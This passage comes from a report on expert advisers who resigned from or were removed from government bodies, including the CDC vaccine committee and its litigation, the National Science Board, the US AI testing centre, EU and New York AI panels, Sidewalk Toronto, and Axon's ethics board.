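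The complaint about appointments has some merit, and Michael Regan dismissed the EPA's advisers in 2021 for broadly similar reasons. Financial ties to manufacturers are also a fair concern, but Kennedy dismissed every member instead of only those with conflicts. He had also just changed the policy on COVID-19 vaccines without consulting any committee, which suggests that he did not mainly want more independent advice.

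### The new members and the new schedule

Kennedy named his first replacements on 11 June and added more in September and the following January. He also stopped medical societies from taking part in the committee's working groups, calling the societies "special interest groups".

The new committee supported some vaccines. In June 2025 it reaffirmed the recommendation of yearly flu vaccination for everyone aged six months and over. It also recommended clesrovimab, a new product that protects babies against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious lung infections. At the same meeting it voted to end the use of flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative.

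In September 2025 the new committee changed its advice on COVID-19 vaccines from vaccinating everyone to "shared clinical decision-making", in which each patient decides with a doctor or other health professional. Most insurers still have to cover vaccines in this category under the 2010 health care law (Roll Call's *Kennedy’s vaccine advisory panel upends shot recommendations*, 2025). A proposal to require a prescription for COVID-19 vaccines tied 6–6 and failed when the chair, Martin Kulldorff, voted against it (CIDRAP's *CDC advisers weaken COVID vaccine recommendations but stop short of requiring prescriptions*).

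The hepatitis B vaccine was more contentious. American babies had routinely received a dose at birth. In December the committee voted 8 to 3 to leave the birth dose to individual decision when the mother tests negative for the virus. Kevin Ault, a former committee member, told CIDRAP that the committee had relied on a single study and overlooked dozens of others.

On 5 January 2026 the government cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from 17 to 11 without consulting even the committee members Kennedy had appointed. President Trump had ordered the health department a month earlier to bring the schedule closer to those of other developed countries, and the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, cited discussions with health officials in Japan, Germany and Denmark. The comparison was reasonable, since wealthy countries differ over which vaccines every child needs. But O'Neill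 acted on the recommendations of the heads of three other health agencies, and Murphy found no explanation in the record for bypassing the committee apart from the president's order.

### The officials who resigned

Fiona Havers, a CDC doctor who led the tracking of hospital admissions for COVID-19 and RSV, resigned a week after the dismissals. She said she no longer trusted the government to use the agency's data objectively when making vaccine decisions. The new committee met as planned nine days later.

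The more prominent departures came in late August, when the White House dismissed Susan Monarez, the CDC's director, a month after the Senate confirmed her. Debra Houry, the agency's chief medical officer, and Demetre Daskalakis and Daniel Jernigan, who ran two of its infectious disease centres, resigned at once and said publicly that politics was overriding the agency's science. Like Susan Wood, who resigned from the FDA in 2005, they were officials rather than outside advisers, so they gave up their jobs as well as their influence.

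The dismissal and the resignations drew criticism from both parties. Susan Collins, a Republican senator, called the removal of Monarez "baseless", according to Chain Drug Review's *Confusion clouds CDC vaccine meeting*. Monarez testified to the Senate the day before the committee's September meeting (Scientific American's *Here’s What Happened at RFK, Jr.’s Overhauled Vaccine Panel Meeting*). She said Kennedy had wanted her to commit in advance to approving the committee's recommendations, which he denied.

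The committee still met and voted, and the CDC, now under O'Neill, adopted its advice. Monarez could have obstructed Kennedy more than anyone who resigned, because the committee's recommendations take effect only if the CDC director adopts them. The three senior officials might have slowed O'Neill by staying, but probably not by much, since he rewrote the childhood schedule in January without following the CDC's usual process.

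### The lawsuit

The American Academy of Pediatrics and several other medical and public health organisations sued on 7 July 2025, together with a pregnant doctor who wanted a COVID-19 vaccine. They first challenged only Kennedy's announcement about COVID-19 vaccines. They amended their complaint four times as the government took further action, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Kennedy*, and by February 2026 they were also challenging the new appointments, three of the committee's votes and the January schedule. They relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows courts to strike down federal decisions that break the law or lack a reasoned explanation.

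The government replied that the CDC's schedules were only recommendations and bound nobody. Murphy answered this partly by citing a warning Kennedy had posted on social media when the paediatricians published a rival schedule in August 2025. Kennedy wrote that doctors whose advice diverged from the CDC's list were "not shielded from liability" under the 1986 law. If that was true, the list had legal effects and a court could review it.

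The government also claimed that the law left the schedule entirely to the health secretary's discretion. Murphy asked the government's lawyer whether a court could review a CDC policy of encouraging people to catch measles, and the lawyer said no. Murphy rejected the government's claim. He held that Congress had repeatedly tied vaccine coverage to this committee's advice, so the CDC could not rewrite the schedule without that advice.

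Murphy compared the new members' qualifications with the committee's charter, which lists the expertise they need. The government argued that they all had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields, but he found that at most 6 of the 15 had meaningful experience with vaccines. He concluded that the committee probably broke the legal requirement for balanced membership.

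Murphy also took a broad view of who could sue over this. He reasoned that anyone with a direct interest in a committee's purpose is harmed when its membership is unbalanced. He treated the societies' loss of their places in the working groups only as evidence that the committee's work affected them. By that reasoning, a former adviser who still treats patients might also be able to sue.

The ruling of 16 March 2026 was preliminary: Murphy thought the societies were likely to win but has not made a final decision. He suspended 13 appointments, the new committee's votes and the January schedule. He declined to ban the committee from meeting, but BioWorld's *Judge pauses Kennedy’s changes to ACIP, vaccine schedules* quotes him asking, "how can a committee meet without nearly the entirety of its membership?"

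The table shows what happened to the main changes, based on the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026).

| Change | Did the committee vote on it? | Status after the March 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025: weaker COVID-19 vaccine advice for children, and none for pregnant women | No | In effect |
| June 2025: no flu vaccines containing thimerosal | Yes | Suspended |
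| June 2025: clesrovimab recommended for babies | Yes | Unclear |
| September 2025: individual decisions on COVID-19 vaccines for adults and children | Yes | Suspended |
| December 2025: individual decisions on hepatitis B vaccine for babies whose mothers test negative | Yes | Suspended |
| January 2026: vaccines recommended for all children cut from 17 to 11 | No | Suspended |

The order left in place the COVID-19 decision that had prompted the lawsuit. Murphy thought it might not have been a final decision that a court could review, and that if it was, later changes to the schedule had probably replaced it. The order also cast doubt on the recommendation for clesrovimab, which nobody had challenged, and therefore on whether insurers must pay for it.

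### The appeal, the new charter and the executive order

The government took 44 days to appeal and another 44 to ask the court to expedite the case, as CIDRAP noted in *Welcome! Everything is fine…except there is still no ACIP quorum*. In that request, *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system".

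The appeal covers only the 13 appointments. When three judges heard it on 6 October 2026, some were uneasy about Murphy's order. David Barron, the chief judge, said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address" (Raymond). The court could also reject the claim on other grounds. The government noted in *Defendants Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026) that the judges might hold that the societies had no right to sue over the appointments, or that courts cannot review the appointment of a committee member.

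If the government wins, Kennedy's appointees can return. The January schedule and the committee's earlier votes would stay suspended while the case continues, because the government did not appeal that part of the order. But the returning members could vote for the same changes, and this time the government could say it had consulted the committee.

The health department also rewrote the committee's charter, which Murphy used to assess the appointments, in April and again in May. Compared with the 2024 version, the new charter allows a wider range of expertise among members and puts more emphasis on vaccine safety and gaps in the evidence. The committee is also to consider other ways of preventing disease. Emily Hilliard, a department spokeswoman, told CIDRAP that the changes would improve "transparency, accountability, and efficiency". Richard Hughes, a lawyer for the paediatricians, called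 them an attempt "to make things look better on paper". The wider list of qualifications would make it harder to argue that a future appointee does not belong on the committee, but the statutory rule on balance would still apply.

On 29 May Trump signed an executive order telling the CDC and the committee to review material including the January schedule and take steps to update the childhood schedule. The committee could not meet at the time.

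### A committee without a quorum

By October 2026 the CDC had cancelled two of the committee's meetings and looked likely to cancel a third, due later that month. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, told a conference that autumn that no policies were moving forward, according to *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) in IDSA Reporter, which is published by the Infectious Diseases Society of America, one of the plaintiffs. Her example was an extra early dose of measles vaccine, which the committee would normally have considered during the current outbreak.

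This gap affects new vaccines. The FDA can still approve them, and it recently approved a flu vaccine that did well in tests on older adults (Stobbe, 2026, *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*). But federal law does not require insurers to cover a new vaccine unless the committee recommends it. New vaccines also cannot be added to the committee's list for the Vaccines for Children program, so the families least able to pay may have to wait longest for them.

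The two sides blame each other for the committee not meeting. CIDRAP argued in June that Murphy had blocked only particular appointees, so Kennedy could have appointed qualified people in the usual way and let the committee meet while the lawsuit continued. Matthew Zorn, the Justice Department's lawyer, told the appeal court that Murphy might block any new members too. Nobody has tested whether he would. Murphy did not block two doctors whom Kennedy appointed in February, but only because the societies had filed their request before then. By November the health department was accepting nominations for new members until the end of the year, and the Infectious Diseases Society was encouraging experts to apply, even though it was still suing Kennedy.

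### Competing sources of advice

Doctors, states and insurers began to look elsewhere for vaccine advice soon after the dismissals. The governors of California, Oregon and Washington condemned the dismissals in a joint statement in June 2025. Their states and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance, which published its own vaccine recommendations on 17 September, the day before the new committee met (Becker's Hospital Review, *CDC panel votes to change MMRV, COVID-19 vaccine guidance*). Maine and Illinois planned to issue their own recommendations, and Colorado changed its law so that state officials could consult medical bodies such as the American Academy of Pediatrics (*Lancet* news article, *US states and medical societies chart new paths forward amid turmoil*).

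The Academy's childhood schedule, published in August 2025, gave doctors an alternative to the CDC's. CIDRAP runs the Vaccine Integrity Project, which reviews the evidence on vaccines and publishes its search methods so that others can check its conclusions. Like the former soot panel, the project has no official standing.

These bodies had more practical influence than David Nutt's independent drugs committee in Britain, because states and insurers could act on their advice without the federal government's permission. AHIP, the main association of American health insurers, did not wait for the new committee to vote. It said in September 2025 that, until the end of 2026, its members would keep covering every vaccine that was recommended on 1 September. Tom Frieden, who ran the CDC under President Obama, called this "a huge vote of no confidence" (PBS News' *How RFK Jr.’s hand-picked CDC advisory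 panel voted on COVID vaccines*). The insurers' decision is also useful evidence about the committee's credibility, since they would be paying for the vaccines.

But the insurers' promise was voluntary and did not cover vaccines that came later. No state or medical society can add a vaccine to the federal programme for poorer children. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, another plaintiff, said the societies lacked the resources to replace the committee and called their advice "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one". Patients may also trust vaccine advice less when their state and the federal government disagree. By autumn 2026 Daskalakis, one of the officials who had resigned, was telling doctors to check anything new on the CDC's website against other sources.

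### What each group changed

The lawsuit had mostly restored the childhood schedule to its January 2025 form eight months after the societies filed it. None of the resignations had achieved anything similar. The lawsuit succeeded because Congress had given the committee's advice legal effects, which gave Murphy something to review. A committee that no statute mentions would probably be harder to defend in court.

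The societies' success also left the country without a working vaccine committee. Murphy did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members, and no court can make a health secretary choose good advisers or listen to them. The societies presumably thought that no committee was better than one they considered unqualified. That view becomes harder to defend as the FDA approves new vaccines and the old schedule becomes less adequate.

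The members were removed before they could resign in protest over the changes that followed. Their last recommendations, from April 2025, are still in effect, and the schedule that Murphy's order restored is largely the old committee's work. If all 17 had resigned in May over the COVID-19 announcement, they would have given Kennedy the vacancies he created two weeks later. By staying, they at least made him dismiss them, which drew immediate protests from governors. But their staying may not have mattered much to the lawsuit, because the rule requiring balanced membership concerns who sits on a committee, not how the previous members left.

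The officials' resignations are the hardest to link to a particular result. The paediatricians had sued and published their schedule before Houry, Daskalakis and Jernigan left, and the three western governors had already broken with Kennedy. Murphy suspended the new schedule and the appointments mainly on the basis of statutes, government documents and the members' qualifications, which would all have been available if the officials had stayed. Their departure may have helped persuade insurers and other states that the CDC's advice was no longer reliable. They left about three weeks before AHIP's announcement, but Monarez was dismissed at about the same time, and the insurers also knew that the new committee was about to vote on COVID-19 vaccines.

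## Resignations, removals and open dissent on government AI bodies

On 13 May 2025, the sociologist Alondra Nelson resigned from the National Science Board. The board oversees the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the academic research on AI in the United States. Nelson argued that the board had lost its function and that staying would lend it legitimacy. Eleven months later, the White House dismissed all the remaining members. Public resignations like hers are rare on bodies that deal only with AI. The US government's AI testing centre lost two directors between April and July 2026, but there was no full public explanation for either departure. In Brussels and New York, the best-known critics of official AI committees stayed on as members.

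### Why Nelson left the National Science Board

Nelson had been acting director of the White House science office under President Biden, who appointed her to the board in 2024. Mervis (2025), in *NSF board member resigns, saying Trump’s policies have harmed the agency*, called her resignation unprecedented. The board, which Congress created in 1950, sets the foundation's policies and approves its budget, and it also advises the president and Congress on science. The law provides for 24 appointed members, who serve staggered six-year terms, and the foundation's director holds a 25th seat.

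Nelson explained her reasons in an essay for *Time*, which China Heritage reprinted as *Why I’m Resigning*. She had stayed because she hoped public institutions would carry on with their work. In April 2025 the foundation's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, resigned, and the board issued a statement about it without notifying all its members. At the board's meeting in early May, staff reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, could approve or reject grant applications that specialists had already reviewed. A DOGE representative watched the closed session by video. Nelson could still speak freely there, but she called the board a "ceremonial assemblage" and concluded that nothing members said would affect the decisions.

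She also left the Library of Congress Scholars Council that day. The White House had just dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, by email. Two days after dismissing Hayden, it dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, which had just published a report on generative AI. The council advises the library on its visiting scholars and a humanities prize, so Nelson was protesting the treatment of the people who ran the library, much as Martín and Meyer had done at the EPA.

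Nelson's main argument was that when members stay on a board, outsiders may assume that experts are overseeing the agency, even if the government lets the board meet and ignores it. She compared members who stay on such a board to a shopkeeper in Václav Havel's essay "The Power of the Powerless", who puts a party slogan in his window out of habit and so helps to sustain a system that oppresses him. She did not condemn colleagues who stayed, and accepted that they could bear witness or work for reform, but she thought there comes a point "when presence itself becomes an endorsement". She also cited Hirschman and described her resignation as both exit and voice, because leaving allowed her to speak more clearly about what the board had become.

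The argument holds only if someone was reassured by the board's existence. Congress was the most likely to be, since the board advises it and few members of Congress can follow individual grants. The argument is also much stronger against board members who stay silent than against those who object in public. Marvi Matos Rodriguez, an engineer who stayed on the board until her dismissal, later agreed with scientists who had criticised its silence. "We should have been speaking up all along," she said in Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*, a report first published by *Nature*.

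### The dismissal of the whole board

The board lost more of its role after Nelson left. Its chair, Victor McCrary, said the White House budget office had told the foundation's leaders not to share spending plans with anyone else, including the board, which is supposed to approve the budget. This supports Nelson's description. McCrary also pointed out that members had lobbied Congress and industry on the foundation's behalf. The administration had proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half, and Congress rejected that cut for 2026. Many universities and scientific societies also opposed it, so it is unclear how much the board's lobbying mattered, but members who had resigned could not have lobbied in the board's name.

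On 24 April 2026 all 22 serving members of the National Science Board received an email ending their appointments immediately. Some accounts give the number as 25, which is the number of seats on the board. The White House gave no reason at first, but a week later it cited "constitutional questions" raised by a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, as Taylor reported in *Administration Explains National Science Board Firing as Criticism Grows* (2026). In that case, *United States v. Arthrex*, the court found that patent judges were making final decisions that only officials confirmed by the Senate may make. The Senate used to confirm the science board's members too, but a 2012 law ended this, according to The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026).

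The White House's reason has some merit, because the board has legal powers over a large budget. But the Supreme Court solved the problem with the patent judges by letting a confirmed official review their decisions, and it kept the judges in their jobs. The administration could have proposed a similar fix for the board or asked Congress to restore Senate confirmation. Dismissed members suspected other motives. Roger Beachy, a biologist whom Trump had reappointed in 2020, thought the White House wanted to make room for a new council around its nominee for NSF director, Jim O'Neill. Keivan Stassun, an astrophysicist, thought it might have wanted to stop members from lobbying over the 2027 budget. The board was due to meet on 5 May, and members said it was about to release a report on the United States losing scientific ground to China.

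Only Congress can abolish the board, so it still legally exists. Four days after the dismissals, the board's website replaced the list of members with a banner reading "Pending New Appointments". It also left the dismissed members off its list of former members, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies.

By November 2026 the National Science Foundation had been without a permanent director for 19 months. The nominee, O'Neill, who had cut the childhood vaccine schedule as acting head of the CDC, was waiting for Senate confirmation. *Senate Democrats demand hearing for NSF director pick before committee vote* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked for a public hearing on how he would restore confidence in the foundation after the administration had, among other things, dismantled its oversight board. The Senate health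 committee had planned to vote on 18 November without a hearing. It dropped the vote that morning because its Republican chair, Bill Cassidy, was concerned that O'Neill "did not do enough to stand up for science", according to *Senate Panel Vote On National Science Foundation Nominee Is Abruptly Pulled* (SEJ, 2026).

There is no sign that Nelson's resignation changed how the government handled grants or made the White House more cautious about the rest of the board. She gave up about eleven months in a seat whose powers were shrinking, and she put her criticism on record while the board still existed. However, the board lost one of its few members willing to speak out, when the others were saying less in public than some of them later thought they should have.

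### Two departures from the US AI testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people hack computers or make biological weapons. AI companies give it access to their models voluntarily. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

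Its director is a government employee who manages staff and decides what to test. The two departures in 2026 are therefore more like those of Susan Wood at the FDA and the senior officials at the CDC than like Nelson's.

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, and replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. By that account, the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. But Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary that the government had ousted Burns four days into the job, and asked why (Khanna, 2026).

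Press reports usually say Burns lost the job because of his work at Anthropic, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared it a "supply chain risk". The timing makes this explanation plausible, but the department did not mention Anthropic when it gave its reason. If the reports are right, the government was choosing experts partly by their past associations, which makes Burns's case closer to the Home Office's rejection of Niamh Eastwood for the drugs council than to a resignation.

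Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation on 20 July but did not explain the circumstances to Johnson (*Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, had spent several weeks reviewing candidates to succeed Fall. The department's April announcement, as quoted by Mitchell, called Fall the centre's "next Director" and did not mention a temporary appointment. Khanna's letter does not settle whether Fall was forced out, because it describes him as having resigned but also cites reports that the White House ousted him. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc,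 2026) noted that neither Burns's departure nor Fall's came with a detailed public explanation.

A dispute over publication is one possible reason for Fall's departure. In June 2026 administration officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government implemented a new executive order. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported this, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised its story. On 26 June, more than three weeks before Fall left, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior White House officials about it (Budd, 2026). The centre was also missing from a new White House programme on AI and cybersecurity, although Johnson reported that the White House had been relying on it more to judge new models. Fall may have left over any of this, or because the job really was temporary. If he did leave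 over a disagreement, the public did not learn about it from him.

The centre has continued to publish some research, despite reports that it had stopped altogether. In July it and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. NIST has since posted material on that model's successor, which came out in August, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves people's abilities, open for comment until February 2027. Khanna made a narrower complaint about publication, that the centre no longer reported whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's propaganda, which the administration's own AI plan had told it to study.

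In July the department expected to name a new director within weeks, but there was still no permanent one in November. By then the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think the arrangement could bring more prominence and money to the centre, which receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. President Trump had also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI (Duster, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026).

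Neither man is known to have resigned in protest, so these two cases are weak evidence about whether a protest resignation from the centre would work. They do show how quickly a department can replace the head of such an office. Members of Congress from both parties also questioned how the government was running the centre, although its directors had not protested publicly.

### Critics who kept their seats in Brussels and New York

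Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, attacked the work of his own committee in 2019 but stayed on it. The European Commission had appointed the committee, the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI, in 2018 to write ethical guidelines and recommend policy. Metzinger and a colleague were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. These included lethal autonomous weapons and systems that score citizens on their behaviour. In the guidelines it published in April 2019, the group replaced the red lines with a list of "critical concerns" and dropped the word "non-negotiable".

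Metzinger described how this happened in an article for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, "Ethics washing made in Europe". He called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", and blamed the membership, which by his count included only four ethicists and was weighted towards industry. But he also thought they were the best anyone in the world had produced so far. He wanted universities and civil society to take over the process from companies, which is a reason to stay involved.

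The Commission did not change the guidelines, but two months later the same group published policy recommendations that called for a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale. The Commission proposed a prohibition on social scoring in 2021, and the EU's AI Act has included one since 2024. One of Metzinger's two red lines therefore became law within about five years. The other, on autonomous weapons, did not, because the Act does not cover military systems. His article was probably a minor cause, because campaign groups and members of the European Parliament were also pressing for bans, and China's social credit system had made scoring easy for European politicians to oppose. The article did more to damage the group's reputation, since critics could now quote a member who said that industry had too much influence over it.

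A local law of January 2018 created New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force to recommend rules for the software that city agencies use in decisions about people, such as which school a child attends. An earlier draft of the law would have made agencies publish their source code. Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed city officials and outside experts to the task force. The experts asked for a list of the systems in use, but the city would not provide one. Some of them complained to the city council in April 2019, but they did not resign together.

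The task force's official report, in November 2019, set out general principles and proposed a central office to manage the city's algorithms. The following month the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University whose co-founder Meredith Whittaker had sat on the task force, published an alternative report, *Confronting Black Boxes*, with much more detailed recommendations for areas such as policing and education. Its contributors had no more access to the city's systems than the task force did, so they drew on public records, lawsuits and research done elsewhere. As with the independent soot panel, the outside report gave critics something more specific to cite than the official one.

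The results were modest. De Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer on the day the official report came out, so the later report cannot have caused that. His successor, Eric Adams, moved the work into a new technology office in 2022. A city law passed that year requires agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they use, which is close to the list the experts had asked for. The change again came from the city council, which could act without the mayor's agreement. The council had learned exactly what was missing from the members' complaints, although it took more than two years to act on them.

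### Resignations in Toronto and at Axon

Only one of the two advisers who resigned over the Toronto project sat on its public advisory panel, though they are sometimes described as leaving the same panel. Waterfront Toronto, a public corporation set up by the Canadian, Ontario and city governments, had chosen Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a lakeside district full of sensors. The main dispute was over who would control the data the sensors collected from people in the street. Saadia Muzaffar, the founder of TechGirls Canada, sat on Waterfront Toronto's Digital Strategy Advisory Panel. She resigned on 4 October 2018, accusing the corporation of disregarding residents' concerns. About two weeks later Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as a consultant to Sidewalk Labs. She objected that the company would not guarantee that others using the district's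 data would remove identifying details at the point of collection.

The panel continued without Muzaffar. In September 2019 it published a commentary in which it called parts of Sidewalk Labs' plan "frustratingly abstract". The next month Waterfront Toronto got the company to limit the project to its original 12 acres and drop its proposal for a special trust to manage the data. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, citing the economic uncertainty of the pandemic.

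In the nineteen months between Muzaffar's resignation and the cancellation, residents formed a campaign called Block Sidewalk, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued, and the Ontario government dismissed three of Waterfront Toronto's directors. Muzaffar and Cavoukian warned the public early about the data and made it harder to present the critics as people who simply disliked technology. The panel members who stayed supplied the detailed criticism that the corporation could use in its negotiations. The pandemic probably explains the timing of the cancellation, though a project already cut to 12 acres must have been easier to give up.

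Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, changed course much faster. It had set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018, and in spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial of police drones armed with Tasers. On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop Taser drones for schools. Nine members, a large majority of the board, decided to resign. Axon announced on 5 June that it was pausing the project, and the members published their resignation statement the next day.

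The company already knew that members were leaving when it announced the pause, so the resignations very likely contributed to it. The idea of armed drones in schools had also met with widespread criticism as soon as Smith announced it. Axon was easier to influence than a government because it had not started to carry out its plan, its customers were police forces and schools that worry about their reputations, and Smith could not reply, as ministers do, that voters had elected him to make the decision. The members also left together, which Frank Davidoff had thought of trying to organise at the FDA before giving up the idea.

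By resigning, the members lost a chance to influence Axon's later decisions. In 2019 the ethics board had persuaded the company not to put face recognition in its body cameras. After the resignations Axon set up a different advisory council, and in December 2025 it began a trial of face-recognising cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada. The earlier members would probably have objected, but Axon might not have listened, since it had announced the school drones despite their vote.

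### AI advisory bodies in late 2026

The main American, European and UN bodies through which outside experts advise on AI differ most in who can appoint their members and on what terms.

| Body | Legal basis | Who appoints members | Rule on outside interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Executive order, 2025 | The president | Federal ethics rules; company executives can serve |
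| US National AI Advisory Committee | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | The commerce secretary | Federal ethics rules; companies, universities and non-profits can all be represented |
| EU scientific panel of independent experts | AI Act, 2024 | The European Commission | Members must be independent of AI providers and publish their interests |
| EU advisory forum | AI Act, 2024 | The European Commission | Balance between commercial and non-commercial interests |
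| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | The General Assembly, from a list by the secretary-general | Members must disclose conflicts |

In the United States, the most prominent task has gone to the president's science council. The White House told the Associated Press in November 2026 that Trump had commissioned the council to report on the risks of AI. He had named its first members in March (The White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). Academic experts used to make up much of the council, but technology executives such as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Larry Ellison of Oracle now lead it, according to Scientific American. Executives know a great deal about AI and what companies can realistically do, but Zuckerberg's company sells the technology whose risks the council is assessing. That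 is a far more direct conflict of interest than the research grants over which Scott Pruitt removed EPA advisers in 2017.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers the council but gives members no right to publish a minority report, so a dissenter would have to speak at an open session or to the press. Officials can close sessions that deal with classified information, and a report on AI might well require such sessions. Because the council exists by executive order, Trump can dismiss its members or abolish it at any time.

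The National AI Advisory Committee has stronger legal protection because Congress requires it and exempted it from the usual two-year expiry. But the government can still leave its seats empty, as it did with about a dozen Homeland Security boards. Since Trump returned to office, his administration has dismissed hundreds of expert advisers, according to Riddle's *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* (2026).

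Britain relies mainly on officials for technical advice on AI. Ministers closed the AI Council, a committee of outside experts, in 2023, and the main source of advice is now the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute has no regulatory powers, but its staff have close links to the centre of government, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. OpenAI and Anthropic have published weaknesses that the institute found in their models. Leung's predecessor as adviser, the technology investor Matt Clifford, faced criticism over possible conflicts of interest from his investments before he left in 2025, citing family reasons.

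The institute's staff are civil servants, so they may not criticise ministers in public. The 2010 principles that came out of David Nutt's dismissal leave outside advisers free to do so, but they do not cover officials. Staff also see unreleased models that companies share under voluntary agreements, and they cannot reveal what they learn without permission. An official who resigned over a test of one of these models would be in much the same position as P. C. Mohanan in India, able to say that a report existed but not what was in it.

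The EU puts independent scientists and interested parties on separate bodies, which partly answers Metzinger's objection to the 2018 group. Companies, campaigners and academics sit on the advisory forum, while the scientific panel, of up to 60 experts, excludes anyone with ties to an AI provider. The panel can also send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a powerful model poses a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand information or investigate, but does not have to. Panel members must keep companies' information confidential and may not take instructions from anyone. Under the Commission's standard rules for expert groups, members who vote against an opinion can have their reasons attached to it, so they can record a disagreement without resigning or writing to a newspaper.

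The UN panel gives its members the most protection from any one government. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. No government can dismiss a member on its own, and the American vote did not stop the panel from starting work. The panel may only summarise the evidence, not recommend particular policies. Governments will therefore rarely have to reject its advice openly, so its members are less likely to face the kind of clear defeat that has usually led advisers to resign.

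## Shorter cases, counts of resignations and models of when to leave

Many of the resignations described so far are famous partly because something happened afterwards. Five lesser-known protests had little visible effect on policy, although ministers stopped one of the disputed projects within four months. Studies that count protest resignations or model the choice between staying and leaving help to explain who resigns and what they give up, but none measures how often a resignation changes a policy.

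### Five lesser-known protests

In 2010 Britain's Food Standards Agency was preparing a public dialogue on genetically modified (GM) food, which the Labour government had requested. Helen Wallace, director of the campaign group GeneWatch UK, and Brian Wynne, professor of science studies, resigned from the dialogue's steering group around the end of May. Thompson and Millstone's *The Limits of Sound Science* (2010) reports that Wallace considered the dialogue a public relations exercise for the GM industry and a waste of £500,000. Wynne, the group's vice-chair, objected that the agency treated GM as a purely scientific question and ignored other ways of securing the world's food supply. He also complained that the agency's chair, Lord Rooker, had called the public "anti-science", according to Lancaster University's *Resignation of Professor Brian Wynne from the Steering Group* (2010).

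A spokeswoman for the agency replied that it was "business as usual", since the group still had 11 members (Fruitnet). But in September the science minister, David Willetts, announced that the dialogue would not continue in its current format (*Science Minister underlines importance of public engagement at British Science Festival 2010*, 2010). Ministers wanted to work out their GM policy first, according to Food Manufacture (2010).

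The change of government in May 2010 explains the cancellation better than the resignations do. The dialogue was the previous government's idea, and Thompson and Millstone had pointed out before the cancellation that the new ministers were looking for waste to cut. The resignations probably made the project easier to drop. Wallace had good reason to be pleased, but Wynne had wanted a better dialogue and did not get one.

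The National Infrastructure Advisory Council advises the US president on protecting essential systems from cyberattack and other threats. Seven members resigned together on 21 August 2017. Morris (2017), in *Trump Cybersecurity Advisors Resign, Citing His 'Insufficient Attention' to Threats*, puts the membership at 27. Clark (2021), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, counts eight departures out of 28, including one member who left later that week.

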